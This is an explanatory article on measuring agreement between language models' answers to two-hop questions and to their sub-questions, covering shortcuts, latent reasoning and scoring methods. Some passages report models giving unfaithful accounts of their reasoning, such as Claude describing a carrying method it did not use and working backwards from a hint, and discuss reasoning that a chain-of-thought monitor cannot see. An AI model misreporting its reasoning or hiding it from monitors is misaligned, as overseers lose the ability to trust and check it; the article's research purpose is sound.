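# Agreement between a language model's sub-answers and its final answer as evidence of how it reasons

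## What is compared when a model answers a question and its parts?

A composed question is one whose answer depends on the answers to simpler questions, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" A person who has never considered this question works out that the singer is Stevie Wonder, then recalls that his mother was Lula. Researchers ask a language model the whole question and, separately, the two simpler ones. They compare the answers because a correct final answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it. A model that answers "Lula" but cannot name the singer presumably did not get there by first identifying the singer.

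The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024). "Superstition", the song named in the question, is the head entity (e1). Stevie Wonder, who is not named in the question, is the bridge entity (e2), and Lula is the answer entity (e3). Relation r1 links a song to its singer, and r2 links a person to their mother, so the answer to the whole question is r2(r1(e1)). Each relation is a "hop", and a question with two of them in sequence is a two-hop question. Yang and colleagues use only relations that have one answer, or one answer far better known than the rest. Otherwise, a song made famous by several singers would have several bridge entities, and it would be unclear which sub-answer should match.

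The sub-questions here are "Who is the singer of 'Superstition'?" and "Who is the mother of Stevie Wonder?" The model answers each one separately, and these replies are the sub-answers. The question about Stevie Wonder's mother includes the name that the composed question leaves out, but both have the same correct answer, Lula. Anything that pushes the model towards "Lula" regardless of the singer will therefore tend to help it answer both. The question about the singer has a different answer, so a wrong reply to it is more informative about how the model reasons. Researchers use several methods to score the two sub-answers and the final answer.

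### Answering at once and answering in steps

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32). The list that belongs to a token at a given depth is its hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and a feed-forward part, which does further computation on the result. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step, for each token, as

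h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are what attention and the feed-forward part contribute. The plus signs matter. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it, so a result from layer 5 can still be there at layer 25. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) for this reason describes the running sum as a communication channel between layers.

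After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each run, called a forward pass, yields one new token. In *Large Language Models explained briefly*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) compare this loop to restoring a torn film script with a machine that can only predict the next word.

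If the model must answer the "Superstition" question with only a name, it has to produce the beginning of "Lula" in a single forward pass. If it gets there through the two facts, it must look up both during that pass, in the right order. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) illustrate this constraint in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Information moves through the layers in one direction, so if the network stores the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" in layer 20 and the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono in layer 10, it retrieves Lennon's name too late to look up his spouse. They estimate that facts scattered evenly over the layers would fall in the right order about half the time, and more often if the model stores some facts in more than one place.

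Latent reasoning means combining facts inside the network without writing the intermediate answer. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses "latent" in this sense and gives the example "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Recent models can answer such questions immediately with moderate accuracy. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) also applies the term to models specially designed or retrained to do multi-step work in hidden states, but an ordinary model that has to answer immediately can do latent reasoning without these changes.

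The alternative is a chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer, such as "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. His mother was Lula." Once the words "Stevie Wonder" are in the text, the model processes them from the first layer like any other tokens, so it can use every layer to find the mother, regardless of which fact is stored deeper. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the written tokens as working memory and point out that they are the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. A two-hop question is short enough that a model may answer it with or without a chain of thought.

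A written step could also leave out much of what the network had computed when it produced that step. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers can hold about 41,000 bits. These figures are capacities and don't measure how much of a hidden state is reasoning.

### Routes to a correct answer

If the model combines two recalled facts, it should be able to produce each of them when asked, so both sub-answers should be right. A mistake in a sub-answer should also carry over to the final answer. For example, a model that names Michael Jackson as the singer of "Superstition" should answer the composed question with the name of Jackson's mother, Katherine.

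A model may instead have a stored link directly from e1 to e3. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this possibility for the question "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" A model could have seen that question and its answer in training and learned to output "Austin" without knowing how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related. A model with this direct link may or may not know that Dallas is in Texas. For famous places and people it usually will know the parts, since texts that contain the link are likely to contain them too. Its sub-answers will then be right, and the comparison won't reveal the direct link. A model is less likely to have a direct link for the Tesla question, because hardly anyone has had a reason to write Tesla's name next to radon except when discussing this kind of test.

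Sometimes a model can guess the answer from the form of the question. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" has to be a country, few countries have hosted the Games, and the United States has hosted them most often. "The United States" is correct (Johansson was born in 1984, the year of the Los Angeles Games), but a model can give that answer without knowing anything about Johansson. Whether it correctly answers the sub-question about her year of birth probably depends on whether it knows the year. It will probably answer the other sub-question, about the host in 1984, correctly because the same guess works there.

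A model that gets documents along with the question can answer by matching words. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) gives an example in which the question asks what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film where Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days*, and one of the supplied paragraphs mentions a 1999 Guns N' Roses song on its soundtrack. A system can find the band's name and take the year beside it without identifying the film. In the example, the system correctly answers 1999 to both the whole question and the sub-question about the band, but when asked which film has Schwarzenegger as the detective, it answers *True Lies*, the subject of another supplied paragraph.

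Stored links, guesses and word matching are all shortcuts that reach the final answer while skipping a step the question was meant to require. The sub-answers do not distinguish well between these shortcuts. A correct final answer with a wrong first sub-answer is expected from a guess or word matching, but a stored link can also produce it. Two correct sub-answers do not prove that the model combined them, because it can have both facts stored and use neither.

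Yang and colleagues think it unlikely that a single procedure produces a model's predictions outside tightly controlled conditions. They expect several to contribute at once, ranging from shallow matching of words that often occur together to genuine multi-hop reasoning. "Lula" might then get part of its probability directly from the song title and part by way of Stevie Wonder. If so, the question is how much the model recalled and how much it reasoned, and removing one contribution might not change the answer.

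### Three claims about a mismatch

When a model answers the composed question correctly but gets a sub-question wrong, people draw different conclusions that are easily confused. Some conclude that the model had memorised the answer, others that its stated reasoning is unfaithful, and others that it did computation that its output doesn't show.

A correct final answer alongside a wrong sub-answer does not show that the model memorised the final answer, unless guessing and text matching have been ruled out. The argument for memorisation is that a model cannot build its answer from a fact it does not have, so it must have had the answer already. Tang and colleagues conclude only that the systems did not go through the intended steps, and they suspect word matching, which requires no memorised answer. Even this conclusion assumes that the sub-question was a fair test, since clumsy wording can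 trip up a model that has the fact.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model that outputs only the word "Lula" has stated no reasoning that could be unfaithful. If the model writes that the singer is Stevie Wonder and his mother was Lula, but names a different singer when asked separately, the written step starts to look as if it played no part in producing the answer, though the model may also have recalled the singer on one occasion and failed to on the other. Faithfulness is also different from truth. A chain of thought with the wrong singer in it may accurately record how the model went wrong, while a chain made up entirely of true sentences may have had no influence on the answer. A chain can also leave out something important without containing anything false, and Korbak and colleagues call chains of thought incomplete representations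 of the reasoning behind an answer.

The claim about unseen computation concerns where the work took place. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states often carry "a decisive part of the computation" before the text fully shows it. Some computation is always hidden, since every token comes out of a forward pass that no reader of the text can see. The claim is more informative when it names a particular step, for instance that the model identified the singer of "Superstition" without writing the name. If the model really does not know who sang the song, it cannot have silently used that knowledge. A wrong sub-answer that doesn't match the final answer is therefore evidence against hidden two-hop reasoning, though some other hidden process may have been at work.

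Some of these claims can be true of an answer when others are false. When Claude, Anthropic's model, adds 36 and 59, Anthropic finds one internal path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The model therefore computed the answer rather than memorising it, the text did not show that computation, and the explanation was unfaithful. If a model answers only "Austin" and reaches it by way of Texas, the computation is unseen but nothing else on the list applies. If the same answer comes from a stored link, the model has memorised it but has misreported nothing.

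All three can also be true at once. A model might recall "Austin" from a stored link, look for steps that would lead there, and write them down as though they had come first. Anthropic has caught Claude working backwards like this on a hard mathematics problem, starting from a hint about the answer in the prompt. If the model started from a memorised answer instead, the written derivation would leave out both the recall and the search for steps to fit it, and would be a false account of where the answer came from.

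### Why the route matters

A shortcut works only on the cases it covers. The guess about the Olympics is right for Johansson but wrong for anyone born in 1988, when Seoul was the host. A link from "Superstition" to Lula does not help with one of Stevie Wonder's lesser-known songs, whereas a model that first identifies the singer should be able to answer for any song whose singer it knows. The difference also matters for correcting a model. Yang and colleagues note that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the underlying simple facts will never be enough. After someone corrects the stored name of a singer's mother, the model could still give the old name whenever the question mentions the song.

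For people who oversee AI systems, the problem is the written steps. One AI model now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought that omits or invents the decisive step reduces monitorability. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought may contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models scale, partly because they are getting better at reasoning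 without writing it down.

Two-hop questions, such as those about singers and their mothers, also interested safety researchers. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if models could not answer even these without writing out the intermediate step, they would probably have to write out the much longer planning behind a serious harm, and a monitor could read it. Recent models can answer some two-hop and three-hop questions without writing out any steps, so an overseer can no longer rely on that limit.

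## How is agreement between the answers measured?

For each two-hop question, researchers mark the model's answer to the whole question and its two sub-answers as right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Tang and colleagues reported their results in a table of these patterns. The table below is an example for 100 invented questions.

| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Questions | Pattern |
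|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 30 | all correct |
| right | right | wrong | 6 | backward mismatch |
| right | wrong | right | 12 | backward mismatch |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | backward mismatch |
| wrong | right | right | 20 | forward mismatch |
| wrong | right | wrong | 10 | |
| wrong | wrong | right | 8 | |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | |

In a backward mismatch, the model answers the composed question correctly but gets at least one sub-question wrong. For example, a model might correctly answer "Lula" when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", and correctly name Stevie Wonder's mother, but say that Michael Jackson sang the song. That case would be counted with the 12. In a forward mismatch, the model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the composed question wrong.

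### Rates with different denominators

The backward mismatch rate is the share of correctly answered composed questions that have at least one wrong sub-answer:

backward mismatch rate = (6 + 12 + 4) / (30 + 6 + 12 + 4) = 22/52 ≈ 42%

Tang and colleagues call this the "model failure rate", although it counts only questions that the model got right. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) calls it the "unfaithfulness ratio", although the model has written no reasoning that could be unfaithful. The paper also reports the ratio for each of the three patterns, which separates failures on the first sub-question from the other, less informative ones. In the example, the model fails only the first sub-question in 12 of the 52 cases, or 23%.

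The compositionality gap starts from the sub-questions. Among questions whose sub-questions the model answers correctly, it is the share whose composed question the model answers wrongly:

compositionality gap = 20 / (30 + 20) = 20/50 = 40%

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, credit the term to Press and colleagues, who used it in 2022 for failures of this kind in GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick's wording doesn't specify the denominator. It could be read as 20 out of all 100 questions, a gap of 20%, but their plotted results divide by the number of questions whose parts the model got right. When a task allows the two steps in either order, they include a question only if the model gets the steps of both routes right.

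Latent composability is the share of successes among the same 50 questions, here 30/50, or 60%. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) first removes questions that the model may have guessed or answered with written steps, so its published percentages are not simply 100% minus the compositionality gap.

The 42% backward mismatch rate and the 40% compositionality gap are calculated over different sets of questions, which have only 30 questions in common. No question can be both a backward and a forward mismatch. Suppose an improved version of the model answers 10 of the 20 forward mismatches correctly and nothing else changes. The compositionality gap halves to 10/50, or 20%. The backward mismatch rate also falls, to 22/62, or 35%, even though the model still gives the same wrong sub-answers on the same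 22 questions. Someone who saw only the drop in the backward mismatch rate might think the model had come to rely less on shortcuts.

Meng and colleagues divide the number of forward mismatches by the number of wrongly answered composed questions and call the result the "compositional failure ratio". In the example this is 20/48, also about 42%. The ratio can go up when a model gets better. If the model learned to answer the other 28 failed questions and all their parts, the ratio would rise to 20/20, or 100%, while the compositionality gap would drop to 20/78, or 26%.

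*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) uses a different baseline. Its test joins two school mathematics problems so that the answer to one is a number in the other. If a model solves a share S1 of the first problems and S2 of the second, its expected accuracy on the pairs is S1 × S2. The "reasoning gap" compares this with its actual accuracy. In the invented table, the model answers 66% of the first sub-questions and 70% of the second correctly, so its expected accuracy on the composed questions is about 46%. Its actual accuracy is 52%. This comparison shows no deficit in combining facts because the backward mismatches offset the forward ones. Yet the model fails on 40% of the questions for which it answers both sub-questions correctly. The product is also a valid baseline only if success on one part is unrelated to success on the other, which is doubtful for facts about famous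 people.

Compositionality gaps are hard to compare between models because each model's gap is calculated over a different set of questions, those whose parts it answers correctly. A weak model may answer both parts correctly only for questions about celebrities, while a strong one also does so for obscure people. If the parts are harder to combine for obscure people, the strong model will have the larger gap because its set includes those questions. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions whose parts every model answers correctly, and drop any question that one of them may have guessed.

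### Deciding what counts as right

All of these rates depend on how the researchers mark the answers. Tang and colleagues began by requiring an exact match with the reference answer, which made "1986 to 2013" wrong when the reference was "from 1986 to 2013". They then added a looser rule based on F1, a measure of word overlap:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. For the dates, precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is about 0.86. An answer passes if F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when one answer contains the other. For DFGN, one of the systems tested, the share of questions with all three answers right rose from 23.0% to 36.3% under the looser rule.

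If a correct final answer is marked wrong, a fully correct question is counted as a forward mismatch, and this happens often enough in mathematics to change the results. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models could do the intermediate steps of a problem but not the problem itself in 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. A review by GPT-5.5 attributed 22–29% of these cases to marking or format errors, including defective reference answers, which left 24–37% of families. Some of the remaining failures are hard to attribute to marking. On one problem, the small model Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times even when given both answers. Another model solved it with the same help in six of eight attempts.

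Marking answers simply right or wrong is too crude for questions that call for an explanation, such as "Why does ReLU training take less time than sigmoid or tanh training?" (these are functions used inside neural networks). Ko, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, break such questions down into questions about procedures, and break those down into questions about basic concepts. GPT-4 Turbo then gives each answer a score f from 1 to 5. For a question q, they define

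forward discrepancy(q) = max(0, ¼ × [average f of the simpler questions directly below q − f(q)])

backward discrepancy(q) = max(0, ¼ × [average f of the harder questions directly above q − f(q)])

The largest possible difference between two scores is 4, so dividing by 4 puts the result between 0 and 1. If a model scores 5, 4, 5 and 4 on four simpler questions and 3 on the question they support, the forward discrepancy is (4.5 − 3)/4, or about 0.38. If it scores 2 on a simple question but 5 and 4 on two harder questions that build on it, the simple question has a backward discrepancy of (4.5 − 2)/4, or about 0.63.

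When Ko and colleagues average over a dataset, they keep only cases in which the questions on the other side of the comparison have a mean score above 4. This excludes cases where the model does badly at both levels, but a question with one badly answered part can still enter the forward average, since scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 have a mean of 4.25. The average also combines how often discrepancies occur with how large they are. A discrepancy of 0.5 on a tenth of the questions and one of 0.1 on half of them both give an average of 0.05, so Ko and colleagues also report frequency and size separately.

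### Putting the model's own sub-answer into the question

Researchers can check whether a model's answers fit together without knowing the correct final answer. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" If a model answers that the best movie was *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, it should give the same runtime when the question names that film.

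In their notation, p is the sub-question, p′ is a template with a blank, and f(p′, p) is the composed question made by filling the blank with p. The model's answer to any prompt x is g(x), and ~ means "has the same meaning as". The two final answers match if

g(f(p′, p)) ~ g(f(p′, g(p)))

The left side is the answer to the original composed question. The right side is the answer after the model's own sub-answer g(p) has replaced the sub-question. But Chen and colleagues also require p ~ g(p), meaning that the sub-answer is correct. Their check therefore needs no key for the final answer but does need one for the sub-answer. The two conditions produce four cases:

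| Sub-answer | The two final answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | match | consistent |
| correct | differ | inconsistent |
| wrong | match | inconsistent |
| wrong | differ | not counted |

The measure excludes cases where the model gets a sub-answer wrong, because putting a wrong sub-answer into the question changes its meaning. For example, a model that answers 7 for 2 × 3 is not inconsistent if it gives different answers to "(2 × 3) + 4" and "7 + 4".

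Chen and colleagues ran this check on six OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families between August 2022 and June 2023. One task used 400 random arithmetic expressions with numbers from 1 to 999 and brackets nested up to five deep. For an expression such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they asked the model for 2 × 3, replaced the bracket with its answer, and asked for the total again. The other task used GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography that the model had to translate into a formal query language. They counted an answer as consistent if the model correctly translated a phrase such as "city with the most population" and the same code appeared in its translation of the whole question. This test is looser, so it gives an upper bound on consistency.

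Even the best models, davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) and GPT-4, were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% on GeoQuery. GPT-4 did much better than davinci-003 on arithmetic, and all the models improved on GeoQuery when the prompt contained more worked examples. These scores are now out of date, and the models had to answer without writing out steps.

In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model got the sub-answer right but gave two different final answers. This may reflect difficulty more than contradictory beliefs, since replacing a bracket with its value leaves less to calculate. On GeoQuery, about 59% of the inconsistencies came from a translation of the part that did not appear in the translation of the whole. In one example, the model writes two different pieces of code for "Texas". The other 41% came from a wrong translation of the part.

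Chen and colleagues also found that consistency rose roughly linearly with the number of arithmetic answers a model got right. This follows partly from the definition of consistency, which requires a correct sub-answer, so a model that gets more sub-expressions right has more chances to be consistent.

The same paper tests whether a model can predict its own output by having it continue a text and then pick its own continuation from five options. The smaller GPT-3 models scored at about chance. davinci-003 scored 26–31% on Wikipedia text, and GPT-4's best score was 59.9%, on everyday dialogue. The motivation for the test was that a model needs access to its earlier answers to work out later ones. But recognising the next few words of its own text seems a rather different skill from using a fact, so a low score is weak evidence that a model cannot combine facts.

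### Errors that carry over

Chen and colleagues call a model inconsistent if its sub-answer is wrong and its final answers match. For someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, the opposite label would often be more accurate.

The answer to the Tesla question is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86. It is easy to get 87 instead by subtracting his birth year, 1856, from 1943, but he died that January, before his birthday. Suppose a model gives 87 as his age at death, correctly identifies element 87 as francium, and answers the composed question with "francium". Two of its three answers are wrong, but all three are consistent with each other. A wrong final answer that follows from the model's own wrong sub-answer is an inherited error. A model that combines its beliefs would make this error, just as it would name Michael Jackson's mother in the "Superstition" case.

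Suppose the model gives Tesla's age as 87 but answers "radon". The final answer is correct but does not follow from that age. This mismatch suggests a shortcut, or at least that the model did not use the age it gives when asked. The definition does not count it, because the sub-answer is wrong and the final answers differ. So the pattern that suggests combining facts lowers the model's score, but the one that suggests a shortcut does not affect it.

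The definition makes more sense as a test of reliability, which was one of Chen and colleagues' aims. Someone who relies on a model's arithmetic isn't helped by knowing that it added correctly after getting the product wrong. But reliability is separate from coherence, and Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) measure both in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*. They check whether answers match the truth ("external validity") and whether they match each other ("internal consistency"). If a model answers that 12 is not divisible by both 2 and 3, and also that it is not divisible by 6, both answers are wrong but they are consistent. They call this "invalid-consistent", which also describes the francium answers.

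The eight-row table cannot show inherited errors. The second sub-question names the correct bridge entity ("Which element has atomic number 86?"), so a model that answered "francium" to the whole question may still get this part right. The error is then counted among the 8 questions marked wrong, wrong, right, or among the 10 where everything is wrong if the model also misses the second part. Neither row counts toward the compositionality gap. To find inherited errors, a researcher has to also ask the second sub-question with the model's own first answer in it, here "Which element has atomic number 87?"

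An inherited error can be better evidence that a model combines facts than three correct answers. A model that combines facts and one that has memorised the final answer will both tend to give "radon", but only the first is likely to give "francium", since there are 118 elements and hardly any text connects Tesla with that one. With invented numbers, suppose that a model combining its beliefs gives the answer they imply 90% of the time, and that a model using a shortcut gives the correct answer 60% of the time and "francium" 1% of the time. A correct answer then favours combining by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, while the inherited error favours it by 0.9/0.01, or 90 to 1.

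The advantage shrinks when there are few possible answers. With yes-or-no questions, a wrong guess will match the consequence of a wrong sub-answer about half the time. A model could also have memorised the mistake itself, for instance from a web page that credits "Superstition" to Michael Jackson and then discusses his mother. Matching final answers can also come from repeating a guess. A model that thinks Scarlett Johansson was born in 1988 might name the United States as host of the Summer Olympics both in her birth year and in 1988, although South Korea hosted the 1988 Games. A useful control is to measure how often the model gives the same wrong answer when its sub-answer is different. If it also says "francium" for people it believes died at 70, the Tesla result is weak evidence that it used its sub-answer.

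Wrong final answers can also show that the model completed only one step. *Back Attention* (2025) compares the correct answer with two likely mistakes on 568 two-hop questions. The correct answer ranked first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the result of applying the second relation directly to the head entity in 5.3%. Answering with the bridge entity, such as naming Stevie Wonder when asked for the singer's mother, suggests that the model found the singer but did not go on to identify his mother. This is not an inherited error, because the sub-answer was right and the final answer does not follow from it.

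### Agreement with no key at all

In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) drop the requirement that the sub-answer be correct. (Operads are mathematical structures that describe how operations plug into one another.) They ask the model the composed question, then the first sub-question, and then the second sub-question with the model's answer to the first filled in. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the last answer matches the answer to the composed question. The francium answers would score 1.

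Across twelve models and four sets of questions, models with higher agreement were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 on each set. The score is therefore useful for estimating accuracy without an answer key. It is weaker evidence about how a model reached a particular answer, because the same guess or stored association can determine both the sub-answers and the final answer.

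One of their examples asks which place gets the most rain "where Sandy High School is". Llama 3.3 70B correctly placed the school in Oregon and answered "Coastal mountains" both times. The two answers agree perfectly but are marked wrong because the reference answer was "the Coast Range". This isn't an inherited error either, since the sub-answer about the school's location was right.

Disagreement can be equally misleading. When asked which mythology the birthplace of Eutychides was part of, the same model correctly answered "Greek mythology". It also correctly gave the birthplace as Sicyon. But the next sub-question asked only what Sicyon was "a part of", and the model named the region of Corinthia. The score was 0 even though the direct answer was right. The vague wording of the sub-question could explain the difference. Bottman and colleagues suspect that the direct answer came from a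 broad association, since almost anything with an ancient Greek name fits "Greek mythology". They recommend using the score alongside other signals. To pick out the inherited errors among the questions where the answers agree, a researcher would still need to know which sub-answers are wrong.

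## How often do models answer the whole correctly but a part wrongly?

In 2020, Tang and colleagues gave three question-answering systems 1,000 two-hop questions and the sub-questions of each. When a system answered the whole question correctly, it got at least one sub-question wrong about half the time.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection of 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. For each question, the systems read ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors, and selected a piece of text as the answer. A program made the sub-questions by splitting each question into pieces. It split the question about Guns N' Roses and the Schwarzenegger film at the words "a movie". The words after "a movie" became a question about which film it was, and the words before it became a question with a blank for the title. The program filled the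 blank with *End of Days* because that was the title of one of the two useful paragraphs and also appeared in the other. Human annotators then corrected the results and removed questions that did not need two steps.

With exact matching, 49.8% to 60.4% of the correctly answered composed questions had a failed sub-question. Tang and colleagues also published counts under their looser marking rule, which give rates of 38% to 49%:

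| System | Backward mismatch rate, exact match | Backward mismatch rate, looser rule | Mismatches per 100 questions, exact match | Mismatches per 100 questions, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% | 35.1 | 34.8 |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% | 31.8 | 29.6 |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% | 26.5 | 26.0 |

The last two columns show that the looser rule removed hardly any mismatches. It lowered the rates mainly because it marked all three answers right on more questions. Strict marking therefore added about 11 or 12 percentage points to the rates, but many mismatches remain under the looser rule.

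The most common mismatch was a wrong first sub-answer with a correct second one. Under the looser rule, this pattern made up 22% to 25% of each system's correct answers to whole questions. Tang and colleagues suspected word matching because the second sub-question often shared words with the text around the answer. They did not report how many mismatches fitted this explanation.

DecompRC answered a sub-question wrongly in more than a third of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. This is surprising because its designers built it to break questions into parts, and Tang and colleagues used its splitting component to write the sub-questions.

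Researchers already had other reasons to suspect shortcuts in HotpotQA. In 2019, Min and colleagues, and separately Chen and Durrett, showed that models without multi-hop reasoning could answer many of its questions, and Jiang and Bansal added misleading paragraphs to catch models that relied on shortcuts. The sub-questions also let researchers see which step a system got wrong on a particular question.

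Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained a model called BigBird to identify the sentences it needed and list the facts connecting the question to the answer. This training slightly improved its answers to composed questions, raising its F1 word-overlap score from 77.9 to 79.4 on one dataset and from 66.4 to 69.4 on another. But the model became no more robust when the researchers asked it sub-questions. Listing the right facts helped the model find the right answer in only 37.5% of cases.

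### With and without a text to read

A model can match words only if it has a text to match against. *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) compared UnifiedQA, which answered from memory, with RAG, which was given passages. For each sub-question, the researchers chose one passage containing the answer and one distractor. Both models write their own answers instead of selecting a piece of text, and both had trained on composed questions and sub-questions from the ComplexWebQuestions collection.

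| Sub-questions answered correctly | Whole question correct, UnifiedQA (no text) | Whole question correct, RAG (text supplied) |
|---|---|---|
| both | 85% | 88% |
| only the second | 46% | 75% |

These are success rates for questions with a given pattern of sub-answers, not backward mismatch rates. The 75% is the share of whole questions that RAG answered correctly among those where it got only the second part right. In one example, a model wrongly named the Indianapolis Colts, instead of the Seattle Seahawks, as the winners of the 2006 NFC championship in American football. When asked which stadium the winners of that championship play in, it correctly answered CenturyLink Field, the Seahawks' stadium.

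UnifiedQA's 46% shows that a model can answer the whole correctly but a part wrongly even without a text. It could have stored a link from the championship to the stadium, or guessed. RAG's higher figure is what we would expect from word matching, but the two models also differ in design and in how much information they store.

Part of the effect comes from how the questions were built. ComplexWebQuestions has four types of question, and in three of them the first sub-question usually has several answers. One such sub-question asks for the leaders of France in 2012, and the reference answer lists both Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. A model that gave only Sarkozy failed this sub-question but could still answer the whole question correctly, because the final answer was Sarkozy.

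This also affects another of Jiang and colleagues' arguments. They expected models to do much worse on whole questions than on the parts, because errors should add up. Instead, UnifiedQA answered 33.3% of the whole questions correctly and 32.9% of the first sub-questions. RAG's figures were 60.3% and 58.7%. If a model needs the first sub-answer to get the whole right, it cannot be right about the whole more often than about the first part. But on ordinary two-hop questions, the one type that does not rely on lists, the models did do worse on the whole:

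| Ordinary two-hop questions | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 47.5% | 38.7% | 33.4% |
| RAG | 76.2% | 61.2% | 60.5% |

So the most striking result disappears on the questions that most resemble "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" There is still some sign of shortcuts, since both models did better on these questions than they would if success on the two parts were unrelated (about 18% right for UnifiedQA and 47% for RAG). But success on the two parts is probably related, which may explain some of the difference.

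Jiang and colleagues also inserted each model's own answer to the first sub-question into the second, then compared its answer to the second with its answer to the whole question. Across all four question types, the two answers agreed 36% of the time for UnifiedQA and 65% of the time for RAG. The models' answers to the whole question often differed from the ones their own sub-answers led to, especially when the models had no text.

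In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained the models only on sub-questions. Accuracy on whole questions fell by almost half, from 33.3% to 17.0% for UnifiedQA and from 60.3% to 34.0% for RAG, while accuracy on the parts stayed about the same or rose slightly. Training on composed questions had evidently taught the models something that the parts did not, though not necessarily shortcuts. RAG may mostly have needed practice with questions that ask for two steps, since its accuracy recovered to 53.9% when the researchers added training examples that placed the two sub-questions one after the other.

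### Models with no special training on the questions

Large language models can attempt HotpotQA after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without being trained on thousands of its questions. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) gave Tang and colleagues' questions, along with the paragraphs, to Llama-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023. They counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.5.

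The model answered the whole question and both of its parts correctly in 41.4% of cases. It got the whole right but at least one part wrong in 10.7%, and both parts right but the whole wrong in 25%. The backward mismatch rate, which is the share of correct whole answers with at least one wrong part, is therefore 10.7/52.1, or about 21%. The compositionality gap, which is the share of cases with both parts right where the whole was wrong, is 25/66.4, or about 38%.

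The older systems showed the opposite pattern, with 26 to 35 backward mismatches per 100 questions and only 4 or 5 forward mismatches under Tang and colleagues' looser rule. Bhuiya and colleagues' rule is looser still, which makes the backward rates hard to compare, but marking is unlikely to explain a rise in forward mismatches from about 4 to 25. Training is a more plausible explanation. The older systems were trained on composed questions and then tested on sub-questions in an unfamiliar form, while Llama-2 had no such training and did better on the simpler questions. Jiang and colleagues' models also did much worse on whole questions when they were trained only on the parts.

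Bhuiya and colleagues looked for shortcuts in two other ways. They first removed the paragraph that linked the question to the answer. Llama-2-13B's F1 fell from 68.7 to 44.2, so the model could still answer many of the questions. They take this as evidence of shortcuts, but some of the remaining score could come from two-hop reasoning in which the model recalled the first fact from training.

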